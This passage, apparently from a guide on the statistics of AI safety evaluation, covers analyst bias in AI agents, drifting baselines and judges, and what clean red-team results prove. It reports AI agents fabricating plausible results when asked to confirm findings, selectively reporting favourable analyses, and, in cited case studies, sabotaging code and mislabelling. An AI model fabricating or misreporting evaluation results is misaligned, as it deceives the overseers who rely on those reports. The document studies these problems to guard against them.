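The wording of a request can also lead an agent to invent results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), both agents correctly reported that one analysis couldn't be completed. When the prompt asked them to confirm the published findings, they made up plausible outputs, filling the gaps with numbers from the paper. A safety team might similarly ask an agent to "confirm that the new version is as safe as the old one" after half the run has crashed. Meta's rule that every table must come from a fixed tool should prevent this, at least in the tables.

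### Same data, opposite conclusions

Miao and colleagues tested whether AI agents disagree the way human researchers do. In an earlier study, 42 human teams with a stated view on immigration analysed the same survey data, and their estimates tended to match their views. Miao and colleagues gave that data to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a short paragraph, they told each agent to believe either that immigration weakens support for the welfare state or that it doesn't. They gave all the agents the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously.

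Each of the 20 agents per belief tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 to report. Besides immigration, the experiment covered coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Agents with opposing beliefs reached systematically different results on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% of the gap between the human groups. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to break any real link.

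The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as the agents decided what to try next. The final choice of what to report widened the gap. So a platform that records only the reported analysis would miss part of the problem, and even a record of every analysis might not show why the agents chose those analyses over others.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a larger experiment with four older models, using Inspect, a toolkit that many safety testers use. Their three questions were whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold more ideologically consistent views. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate. The prompts ranged from sceptical ones to a demand for the strongest possible support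 for the hypothesis.

An AI auditor read the full transcripts of 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 of them. Even among the runs that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most demanding prompt than under the sceptical one, depending on the question. Auditing reduced this difference but didn't remove it.

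The two studies differ on how much a stated belief matters. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, and the large shifts came from telling it to search for support. Miao and colleagues found clear effects from belief alone, possibly because their agents had to try 100 analyses and choose one, which gave even a mild preference many chances to affect the result. If so, a safety team has less reason to worry about an optimistic sentence in a prompt than about an instruction to keep trying alternatives.

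Agents can also disagree without such steering. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test the same six hypotheses on stock-market data. The agents' results varied considerably, partly because they chose different measures for the same concept.

### Detecting a search after the fact

A reviewer who sees only the final analysis will struggle to tell whether an agent selected it for its result. Miao and colleagues gave an AI reviewer from a different developer summaries of the 160 analyses their agents reported, and it passed 86% as free of major errors. Three human experts rated each of 40 analyses, and 78% passed by majority vote. Pass rates did not differ significantly between agents with opposing beliefs. Most of the analyses were defensible on their own, and the bias came from which ones the agents reported.

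A reviewer can do better with the full transcript. Bertran and colleagues' auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which the prompt called for a search, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. But the search prompts were open requests for a one-sided analysis, so the figures may overstate how well an auditor would detect something subtler.

Gunsilius and colleagues use the fact that, unlike a human analyst, an agent can be reset and run again. Suppose an agent reports an analysis with a p-value of p. Their method draws many random subsets of the data and runs the agent's code on each. It sorts the subsets by whether that analysis gives a p-value of p or less, then reruns the agent from the start on subsets of both kinds to see whether it chooses the same analysis. If a₁ is the share of reruns that choose it on the favorable subsets and a₀ the share on the others, the corrected p-value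 is

p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

In an invented example, the original p-value is 0.03. If the agent chooses the analysis in 60% of reruns on favorable subsets but in 25% of reruns on other subsets, the corrected p-value is about 0.07, which is no longer significant. If it chooses the analysis equally often on both, the p-value stays at 0.03. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate back to roughly 5%.

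The method needs many reruns, and it works poorly if the agent rarely chooses the same analysis twice. It also assumes that the person fixed the prompt before seeing any results, so it can't correct for the Meta employee who saw a disappointing result and then asked about removing a date.

### Using many agents to map the choices

The low cost that makes p-hacking easy also makes it practical to check how far a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. Miao and colleagues ran agents that each took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. For about $100, they ran 60 agents with opposing or neutral beliefs on the immigration question, recorded every analysis, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. The range covering the middle 95% of the estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. For that question, the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than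 sampling survey respondents did.

They also propose an "m-value", the probability that an acceptable analysis, drawn at random from such a collection, gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Suppose the chatbot team reports a harm rate of 4.6%, and agents produce 200 acceptable ways to score the same stored replies. If only six of them give a rate of 4.6% or lower, the one-sided m-value is 3%, and the team should explain its choice. Miao and colleagues mention evaluating AI models as a possible use but haven't tried it.

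A low m-value shows only that an analysis is unusual. The team's scoring might be the most careful of the 200. A typical result can also be wrong if most of the agents made the same poor choice.

The specification curve described earlier needs a list of defensible configurations, and agents can suggest choices that the team didn't think of. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built a system that finds such choices in finished analyses. They applied it to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' analyses of the referee question and to 19 analyses by human teams. Language models read the code, extracted each decision, and grouped the alternatives into forks.

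The system found 317 forks, of which 17 were both common and contested. The method for calculating standard errors was most closely associated with the verdict, but this is only a correlation because the choices weren't assigned at random. About 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. A third of the decisions that Bertran and colleagues extracted from the agents' analyses didn't fit their prepared categories.

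The exercise cost $804 in model use, which might be more than a small evaluation itself costs. The map also isn't fully stable. Repeating the grouping on identical input produced between about 281 and 317 forks, although the common ones were much more consistent. Using a different Claude model to read the analyses roughly doubled the measured rate of unreported decisions.

### Blind spots that agents share

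Agreement among agents is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 20 agents has a 30% chance of overlooking a certain fault. If their mistakes are independent, more than half of them will overlook it only about 2% of the time. If they share a blind spot, so that either all of them see the fault or none do, the whole group will overlook it 30% of the time, and adding more copies of the agent won't change that.

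Bertran and colleagues list blind spots shared by the auditor and the analysts as a limitation of their work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts. The auditor rejected 18% of Sonnet's analyses and 26% to 48% of the other models'. Sonnet may have done better work, but the auditor may also have been more likely to accept mistakes it would have made itself. ForkSCOPE is even more exposed to this problem, because Claude models read and sorted analyses written mostly by a Claude model.

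Miao and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side. They rebuilt their collection of analyses with Codex and a model from OpenAI, and the human reports ranked in nearly the same order of extremeness (a rank correlation of 0.93). This makes it unlikely that the collection reflects the quirks of one developer's model. Both models could still share gaps, since different developers train on much of the same text. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried. Miao and colleagues found that 13.5% of the human results fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' range. They regard this excess as a sign of selective reporting, but some of it could arise because the agents explored too narrow a range.

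Shared blind spots therefore make running many agents less useful, but it is still worth doing. If the agents reach conflicting conclusions by defensible methods, the conclusion depends on the analyst's choices, even if the agents share blind spots. Unfortunately, the result a safety team most wants to rely on is agreement that a chatbot is safe, and this is weaker evidence because the agents may all have missed the same problem.

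On a safety platform, the agent that interprets the evaluation may be the same model as the one under test, or closely related to it. The nearest direct evidence from AI safety is *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which presents case studies of frontier models acting as agents in invented high-stakes situations. The failures included sabotaged code and mislabelling. These cases can't show how often an agent would misreport a real safety evaluation, but they raise the possibility that one might do so for reasons other than pleasing its user.

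A team can reduce the risk by using agents from several developers and having people add analyses that no agent proposed. It can also plant a known fault in a copy of the stored replies, such as a batch of harmful answers that the judge has marked harmless, and count how many agents notice it. If all 20 miss it, their agreement on the real results is weak evidence.

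## Outdated baselines

Rerunning an old model costs money, so dashboards often compare a new run with a result stored months ago. The gap between them then includes the effect of everything that changed in the meantime, not just the model.

Suppose the old version of the chatbot gave harmful answers to 4.0% of requests in March. Over the summer, the platform switched to a newer judge. In September the new version scores 3.0%, and the team reports that harmful answers have fallen by a quarter. But the new judge gives the old version's stored replies a score of 2.5%, so under the same judge the new version gives 20% more harmful answers than the old one. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes enough requests to ignore chance.

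If h(model, judge) is the measured harm rate, the reported change has two parts:

h(new, new) − h(old, old) = [h(new, new) − h(old, new)] + [h(old, new) − h(old, old)]

−1.0 = (3.0 − 2.5) + (2.5 − 4.0) = 0.5 − 1.5

The first bracket is the effect of the new model and the second is the effect of the new judge, but the dashboard shows only their total.

The new judge might be more lenient because it misses harmful replies, or because it no longer flags harmless ones. Testing both judges on an anchor set, a fixed set of items with known correct scores, can show which. Suppose the set contains 80 replies that people have confirmed as harmful. The old judge flags 72 of them (90%), the new judge flags 45 (56%), and neither flags any harmless replies. Dividing each measured rate by the share of harmful replies that the judge catches gives a true rate of about 4.4% for the old version and 5.3% for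 the new one. This assumes that each judge catches the same share of harmful replies in real use as in the anchor set.

The anchor set also needs plenty of harmless replies. Since about 95% of the chatbot's real replies are harmless, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of those adds almost one percentage point to the harm rate. The chance that such a judge will wrongly flag none of the harmless anchors, leaving the fault undetected, is 60% with 50 anchors and about 5% with 300.

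### The model behind a fixed name

Most teams use a model by sending requests to a provider's service under a name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The date should fix the version, but the provider can still change the model or its system prompt without changing the name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression of the model's weights, replacement with a model trained to imitate the original, and changes to the system prompt as possible changes.

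*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. A program sends the single letter "x" and asks for one fragment of text in return. Some services also report the probabilities the model assigned to the top candidates for that fragment. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the program averages them over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces. On small test models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with at least $146 for the two alternatives tested in the paper.

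A study of 189 endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) over more than four months in 2025 found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At a constant rate, an endpoint would have about a 35% chance of changing at least once in the six months after a baseline was measured. But the rate varied greatly between providers, from none across OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks. Almost all the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the weights.

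Nobody has confirmed these changes. Two providers declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and it can't show whether the model has become more or less safe. It also needs the probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned them.

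Two studies from 2026 repeated an experiment on a dated OpenAI model and reached opposite conclusions about drift. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) had an agent adapt its answering style to a GPT-4o judge's preferences. A coefficient measured how much the style learned on one type of task affected the style used on another, with anything above 0.5 counting as strong. It averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions in May and was exactly zero in all eight in June. Liu calls a silent update the only plausible explanation.

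The evidence for that is weak. Liu had used the model through a reseller, and a June 27 rerun of the same dated version through another service showed the strong effect again. The process is partly random, so an exact zero every time suggests that the agent's preferences never moved, perhaps because of a technical fault. That is a guess, but it fits the later rerun better than a lasting change to the model would. This is a good reason to record which service a run used as well as the model's name.

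*Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (Pereira, 2026) found little drift in a dated version of GPT-5.4, which solved 93% of 164 programming tasks in April and May and 92% in August. The outcome was the same on 97.6% of the tasks. These results suggest there was no large change, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 4-point fall to a 1-point rise, so they don't rule out the 2-point change our chatbot team cares about. Safety could also change while programming performance stays the same.

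An earlier pilot on 30 of the tasks showed an apparent improvement, from 63% to 77%, but it deliberately included many tasks that the model had failed the first time. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so the model was likely to do better on those tasks in a rerun even if it hadn't improved. A safety team would make the same mistake if it checked for drift by rerunning only the requests that had produced harmful answers. The harm rate would appear to fall even if nothing had changed, so the team should pick requests for a spot check at random.

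### When a newer judge replaces an older one

Companies often replace a judge when a newer model comes out, and many assume the newer one will be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this assumption with three pairs of open-weight models. They froze both versions of each judge, the prompts and a pool of 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had already identified flaws in many of them. Forty-eight proposals in the pool served as anchors, including 12 that were clean and 12 that were flawed.

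The table gives each shift in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores usually vary between proposals. The fourth column shows how much of a company's selection changed when the judge changed, assuming the company selects the top 30% of proposals.

| Judge change | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Top 30% replaced | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
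| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The newer judge was clearly more lenient in two cases. Gemma's average shift on the other proposals could be due to chance, but it combines larger shifts in opposite directions. The new Gemma judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third.

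The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one. When asked only to list defects, it separated flawed proposals from clean ones better than its predecessor had. Rewording the prompt restored some variation in its scores. The judge also worked reasonably well on code, where no single score made up more than 31% of the results. A judge that passes a check on one kind of material may therefore fail on another.

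The 59% turnover overstates the effect of the new version, because the old Mistral judge was inconsistent. When it scored the same proposals twice, 38% of its top 30% changed. The last column of the table, which comes from a separate comparison of single passes, shows how far the turnover between versions exceeds the average turnover between two passes by the same version. By that measure, Gemma's new version caused the most reordering.

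Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an item x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b),

where z(x) is the judge's assessment of x on each criterion, w is the weight of each criterion, b is an offset, and g turns the total into a score. A new version can change any of the last three, and each change needs a different remedy:

- If b changes, all scores move in the same direction and the order stays the same. The team can calibrate, which means fitting a conversion from old scores to new ones on the anchors.
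- If w changes, some items swap places. No conversion can fix this, because two items with the same old score may deserve different new ones. The team has to rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
- If g becomes nearly flat, almost everything gets the same score. The team should not use the new judge.

One proposal is to audit the judges with about 200 calls before a switch. The team first rejects the new judge if it gives more than half the anchors the same score or barely separates clean items from flawed ones. Next, the team rescores if the two versions agree with each other on the ranking less than each agrees with itself on a rerun. Finally, it calibrates if more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change.

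Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tested them on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and 12.5% of decisions changed, so the audit recommended calibration. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 and 33% of decisions changed, which calibration reduced to 19%. The second pair, both DeepSeek models, shifted 0.42 towards leniency. The audit recommended calibration again, but Zhang and Yang didn't check this pair on a larger pool. The anchors had overstated Gemma's shift and understated GPT's, so they are better for detecting a problem than for measuring its size.

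Neither trial tested the ranking check. The GPT versions agreed with each other slightly less than each agreed with itself, and the same was true of the models in all three open pairs. Applying the ranking check strictly would have meant rescoring every time.

The study scored research proposals, not harmful outputs, so its numbers don't apply to safety judges, but the three types of failure probably do. The third is especially dangerous because a judge that calls nearly every reply harmless will produce a harm rate close to zero, which the team may mistake for evidence that its model is safe.

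### Telling a changed judge from a changed model

That audit works when the team knows the judge is about to change. If the judge runs on a provider's service, the provider may change it without notice, and a sudden fall in scores could come from a change in either the judge or the model under test.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two by having the current judge regularly rescore stored replies with human labels, called anchors. A change in the chatbot can't affect these stored replies, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed. The method uses a sequential test like the one described earlier, so the team can check the evidence after every anchor.

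Li deliberately changed a judge in two ways, first on ratings of chatbot replies and then on summaries. The method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs on the chatbot data and never attributed the change to the system under test. A stricter grading prompt was harder to attribute because it also set off the alarm for the system, but the method still identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot data and in all 240 on the summaries. By contrast, the common practice of repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level after every new observation gave false alarms in 75% of cases where nothing had changed.

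When the alarms for the judge and the chatbot go off close together, Li's rule always attributes them to the judge, because the chatbot's alarm depends on the judge's scores. If the chatbot gets worse in the same week as the judge changes, the rule will miss the decline. When the rule points to the judge, the safety team should therefore rescore recent replies rather than dismiss the alarm.

### Software, test items and threats

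An upgrade to the scaffold can change scores by altering the time limit, the tools or the way it reads answers. The platform can detect upgrades by recording the version of every software component. The team can then measure an upgrade's effect by running the same model on the same requests with both the old and new software.

METR (2026) changed both its software and its test items when it updated its estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. It moved from Vivaria, its in-house system, to Inspect. It also increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and removed or modified tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. It then re-estimated 14 models on the new set-up, and the results changed somewhat. If it had tested only new models on the new set-up, readers could have mistaken the effect of the change for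 progress.

The platform can easily detect edits to test items by storing a checksum, a short code that is computed from the test file and changes if anyone alters a single character. If the checksum has changed, the team can compare the models on only the items that both versions share.

A published baseline can also turn out to be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. A team that had copied the original figures would have to notice the correction on its own, so a stored baseline should include its source and the date someone last checked it.

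Test items can also become outdated without being edited. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, screened 11 tests for items on which at least one of three recent GPT models succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. In MMLU-Pro, only two of 30 sampled items qualified. If models almost always get the rest right or almost always get them wrong, the test has little room to show a change.

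Changes in the threats that the test items represent are the hardest to detect. A set of phishing requests from two years ago may leave out methods that criminals use today, and a checksum can't detect this. Someone has to collect new requests regularly, for instance from abuse reports, and run the same model on both sets. If the old chatbot gives harmful answers to 4% of the old requests and 9% of the new ones, the stored 4% is a poor guide to its current risk, even though the model, judge and software are the same. The new requests may just be harder, so people also need to check that they are realistic.

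### Stable averages that hide worse answers

Even an up-to-date baseline can mislead if the team compares only averages. The old and new versions of a model might each give harmful answers to 20 of 500 requests, even though the new version has stopped helping with phishing and started helping with stalking.

Xu and Wu measured how often averages hide such changes in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 900 questions covering academic knowledge, difficult mathematics and instruction-following, and asked each question 50 times. They counted a change as reliable if it was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction and the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points.

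From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on instruction-following rose by only 1.9 points, but 11.3% of the items improved reliably and 8.3% got reliably worse. All nine comparisons (three pairs of models on three tests) included both improvements and regressions. The shares of items that changed would probably be lower on tests in general, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models had room to change.

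Confirming the 457 reliable changes took repeated tries, fifty per item, because a single try from each model can't establish that any particular item has changed. With one try drawn at random for each model, 175 items went from right to wrong, but only 87 of those were reliable regressions. A team that finds newly harmful answers after a single run should therefore rerun those requests several times with both models before concluding that any of them is a regression.

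Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which answers would get worse after an update without running the whole test. They used signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its output probabilities had moved. On open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no signal worked best across all tasks and updates. For now, a team has to run the items to find out which answers got worse.

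Average scores can also change a lot between releases. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on truthfulness, bias, toxicity and refusals. From one generation to the next, scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points, 3.6 times the change expected if the models had stayed the same. Of these changes, 47.5% were for the worse. Qwen's score on a bias test, for example, went from 40.7% to 65.0%, then back down to 43.0%.

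The models were small, some newer versions were larger than their predecessors, and most of the tests were modified from the originals. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that an old release's safety score applies to a new one. Neither this study nor Xu and Wu's is evidence of silent changes, because all the new versions had new names. The best evidence for silent changes is still the monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues, which can't show how those changes affect safety.

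### Running the old model alongside the new one

The most reliable protection is to run the old model again with the same configuration as the new one. The platform should mix the two models' requests in random order, so that a slow server or a change in the judge halfway through affects both. If it also runs the old model twice (an A/A test), the team can see how much results vary between identical set-ups.

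The team should then compare the answers request by request. In the first example, the old chatbot gave 20 harmful answers out of 500 and the new one gave 30, with a p-value of 0.15. Suppose that 15 requests got harmful answers from both versions, 5 from only the old one and 15 from only the new one. The 15 shared requests don't help distinguish the versions. If the versions were equally safe, the harmful answer to each of the other 20 requests would be equally likely to come from either version. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would then have a probability of about 0.04, so the same totals now give considerably stronger evidence that the new version is less safe.

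If only the judge has changed, rescoring the old model's stored replies with the new judge is enough. This requires the platform to keep full replies as well as scores. Rescoring can't correct for a changed scaffold, because the stored replies were generated with the old one.

Pinning versions reduces surprises. A team can request dated versions of models, fix its software versions and number the versions of its metric definitions. The suspected changes in 2025 suggest that a provider could still change the model behind a dated name. The strongest option for a judge is an open-weight model on the company's own machines, where nobody outside can alter it. This judge will fall behind newer models, so the company will eventually have to replace it and run the anchor audit.

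A stored baseline should expire as soon as the judge, scaffold, test items or scoring rules change. It also needs a time limit, because the platform can't detect every change. At the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues observed, the chance of at least one suspected change is about 7% in 30 days and 19% in 90 days. At the rate for Fireworks, it is about 42% in 90 days. Fan and colleagues conclude that their data don't support a single interval for all cases, so a company should set the limit based on the provider and how important the result is.

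The platform can enforce all this by blocking the display of a score gap between two runs with different configurations, or by listing the configuration differences beside the gap. It should also select the baseline automatically, so that a team can't pick the old model's worst stored run.

### Costs, and models that no longer exist

Running both models roughly doubles the cost of an evaluation. The extra cost may be a few dollars for a chatbot test with 500 short requests, but it is substantial for an agent that works for hours on each task. Several teams can share one fresh baseline on the same day to save money, but this introduces the correlated errors described earlier.

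Rescoring stored replies is much cheaper than rerunning the old model. Li reports a price of about $0.0016 per call to a strong judge, so scoring 500 short replies costs around 80 cents. It is therefore sensible to rescore the anchors regularly, rescore stored replies whenever the judge changes, and rerun the old model for every release decision or public claim of improvement. Between releases, rerunning 100 randomly chosen requests will catch a broken scaffold but not a rise in the measured rate from 4% to 6%.

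OpenAI notes in its report on GPT-5.5 that the figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. This gives a fairer comparison with what people use today, but it doesn't show whether the new model is safer than the old one was at launch. A team should decide which comparison it needs.

Sometimes the provider has retired the old model. If the team saved the model's replies, it can rescore them. If it has only the old score, it can estimate a new one using a third model that it tested under the old configuration and can still run. Suppose the retired model scored 4.0% under the old configuration, while the third model scored 5.0% then and scores 3.5% now. The third model's rate has fallen by 30%, so the retired model might score about 2.8% today. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that the new configuration changes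 both models' rates by the same proportion. In Gringras's experiments, the same scaffold made one model more sycophantic and another less so. The team should repeat the estimate with several such models and abandon the comparison if the results differ widely.

Without a usable baseline, the team can still hold the new model to an absolute limit, such as at most 5% harmful answers, but can't claim it is safer than its predecessor. Providers usually announce retirements in advance, so the team can run the old model one last time under the current configuration, with extra requests, and keep all the replies.

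## What a clean result can and cannot show

A team without a usable baseline can still hold its model to an absolute limit, and the most reassuring score is zero. Suppose the team sends its chatbot 520 harmful requests, the number in a widely used public set called AdvBench, and the judge marks none of the replies as harmful. The measured rate is 0.0%, but a model that occasionally gives harmful answers can get through 520 requests without giving one.

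### The bound after zero harmful answers

If the model answers a share p of such requests harmfully, and the n requests are independent, the chance of a clean sheet (no harmful answers at all) is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sheet, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 520 the result is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, so 0.57% is a 95% upper confidence bound. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule became well known in medicine after a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned doctors that seeing no complications doesn't mean the risk is zero.

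Rates well below the 0.57% bound are even harder to rule out. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 requests. Over a million conversations with requests like these, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 harmful answers, and 0.57% means about 5,700.

A judge that misses harmful replies raises the upper bound on their true rate. The newer judge in the earlier example caught only 45 of 80, so if it flags nothing in 520 replies, the bound is about 1.0%.

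The bound also rises if the team makes a claim about several harms at once. Suppose the judge checks each of the 520 replies for ten types of harm and finds none. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give a simple bound that covers all M types together, ln(M/0.05)/n, which here is also about 1.0%. They warn against using M = 6 if only six of the ten types were absent, because the team would be choosing those six based on the data and the bound would no longer hold 95% of the time.

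### How far a clean sheet should change anyone's mind

A confidence bound doesn't tell a company how strongly the result favors a safe model over an unsafe one. Bandana Kaur works this out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. She compares two hypotheses, one in which the model's harm rate is p_u, which is too high, and one in which it is p_s, which is acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a clean sheet it is

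Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. If Λ₀ is 1, the result is no evidence, and if Λ₀ is near 0, the result is strong evidence of safety.

Kaur mostly sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one. If the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a clean result on 520 requests has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, so someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely would now give the unsafe one a 7% chance. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person would still give the unsafe hypothesis a 44% chance.

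She calls the largest shift that one result can produce within a given budget the "evidential ceiling" of the test. With a fixed list of requests, no result argues more strongly for safety than a clean sheet, so Λ₀ sets the ceiling in that direction. A team that wants to reach a ratio of τ needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

requests. The right τ depends on the stakes. Suppose the hypotheses start out equally likely and releasing an unsafe model costs 100 times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one. Then τ should be 0.01, which takes 915 requests if the unacceptable rate is 1% but 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

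| Unacceptable harm rate | Chance of a clean sheet on 520 requests | Requests to keep that chance below 5% | Requests to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

A clean result is weak evidence about very rare harms. If a company can afford to test 100,000 requests and the unacceptable rate is below about one in 72,000, a clean result can't even halve the odds that the model causes harm at that rate. Kaur argues that companies should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. She doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, since nobody has good figures. A more sensitive scoring rule can help, because also counting borderline answers makes the event more common and therefore easier to detect.

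Kaur's paper equally defends benchmarks against the view that they are nearly worthless. A clean result is evidence that a harm is not common. A chatbot with the 4% harm rate of the earlier examples would get through 500 requests without a harmful response about once in 700 million attempts. At a 1% rate, AdvBench is large enough to cut the odds tenfold, which she considers a stronger claim than any in current company reports.

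Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. If the unacceptable failure rate is twice the acceptable one, the two results are equally strong evidence over 520 requests when the unacceptable rate is about 0.13% (in general, about 0.69/n for n requests). A failure is stronger evidence when the harm is rarer than that, and a clean result is stronger when it is more common. But she points out that above about 0.27%, one failure in 520 is itself evidence for the safer hypothesis, because an unsafe model would usually fail more often. At 1%, it would fail about five times. Above 0.27%, then, both results point towards safety, the clean one more strongly. One reproducible failure is nearly conclusive evidence that a model can produce a certain output, but a clean result is very little evidence that it never will.

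Kaur then checks the size of eight public test suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts that the table requires at a rate of 1%, but the largest has only 2,100, fewer than the 2,995 required at 0.1%. Comparing two models is harder than putting a limit on one, and the suites would detect a drop in the rate from 1% to 0.5% only 15% to 59% of the time. The audit covers size rather than quality, because Kaur assumes the same harm rates for every suite. Two of the eight don't measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test for excessive refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

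### Requests that resemble each other

All these figures assume independent trials, but people who write test requests often start from a few dozen ideas and reword each one. Suppose the 520 requests are 52 scenarios in ten wordings each, and the model responds the same way to all ten wordings of a scenario. The team then has only 52 independent trials, and the bound after a clean result is 5.6% instead of 0.57%.

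Replies to different wordings of the same scenario usually agree only partly. Survey statisticians measure the effect of this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per scenario and ρ is the correlation between replies within a scenario. With ten requests per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 520 requests then give about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final figure.

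Repeated runs of the same requests raise the same problem. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tests protective software for language models. Without the software, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all 75 harmful items from three benchmarks in each of three runs. The bound is 1.3% if the 225 replies were independent, but 3.9% if the model always handles an item the same way, because there are then only 75 trials. With the final version of the software, the measured rate was 2.7%, which did not differ significantly from zero when the analysis compared items rather than replies.

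Evaluators don't always make clear which unit they count in published results. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which said that four of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. The company had sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes go wrong but not the share of responses that do, even though responses are what users receive.

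### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no worse"

Suppose the team does have a baseline. The old chatbot gives 5 harmful answers to 300 requests (1.7%) and the new one gives 9 (3.0%). The p-value is about 0.28, so the dashboard shows no significant difference, and somebody writes in the release notes that the new version is no worse.

The gap is 1.3 percentage points. If the two runs are independent, its standard error is

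√(0.0167 × 0.9833/300 + 0.03 × 0.97/300) ≈ 0.0123,

or 1.23 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.1 to +3.7 points. The new version could be somewhat safer, or it could give about three times as many harmful answers as the old one.

The non-inferiority test described earlier instead checks whether the whole confidence interval lies below the margin, the largest increase the team would accept. A one-sided test at the 5% level uses the upper end of the 90% interval, which here is 3.4 points. If the margin is 2 points, the new version fails, although it would pass a gate that requires "no significant worsening".

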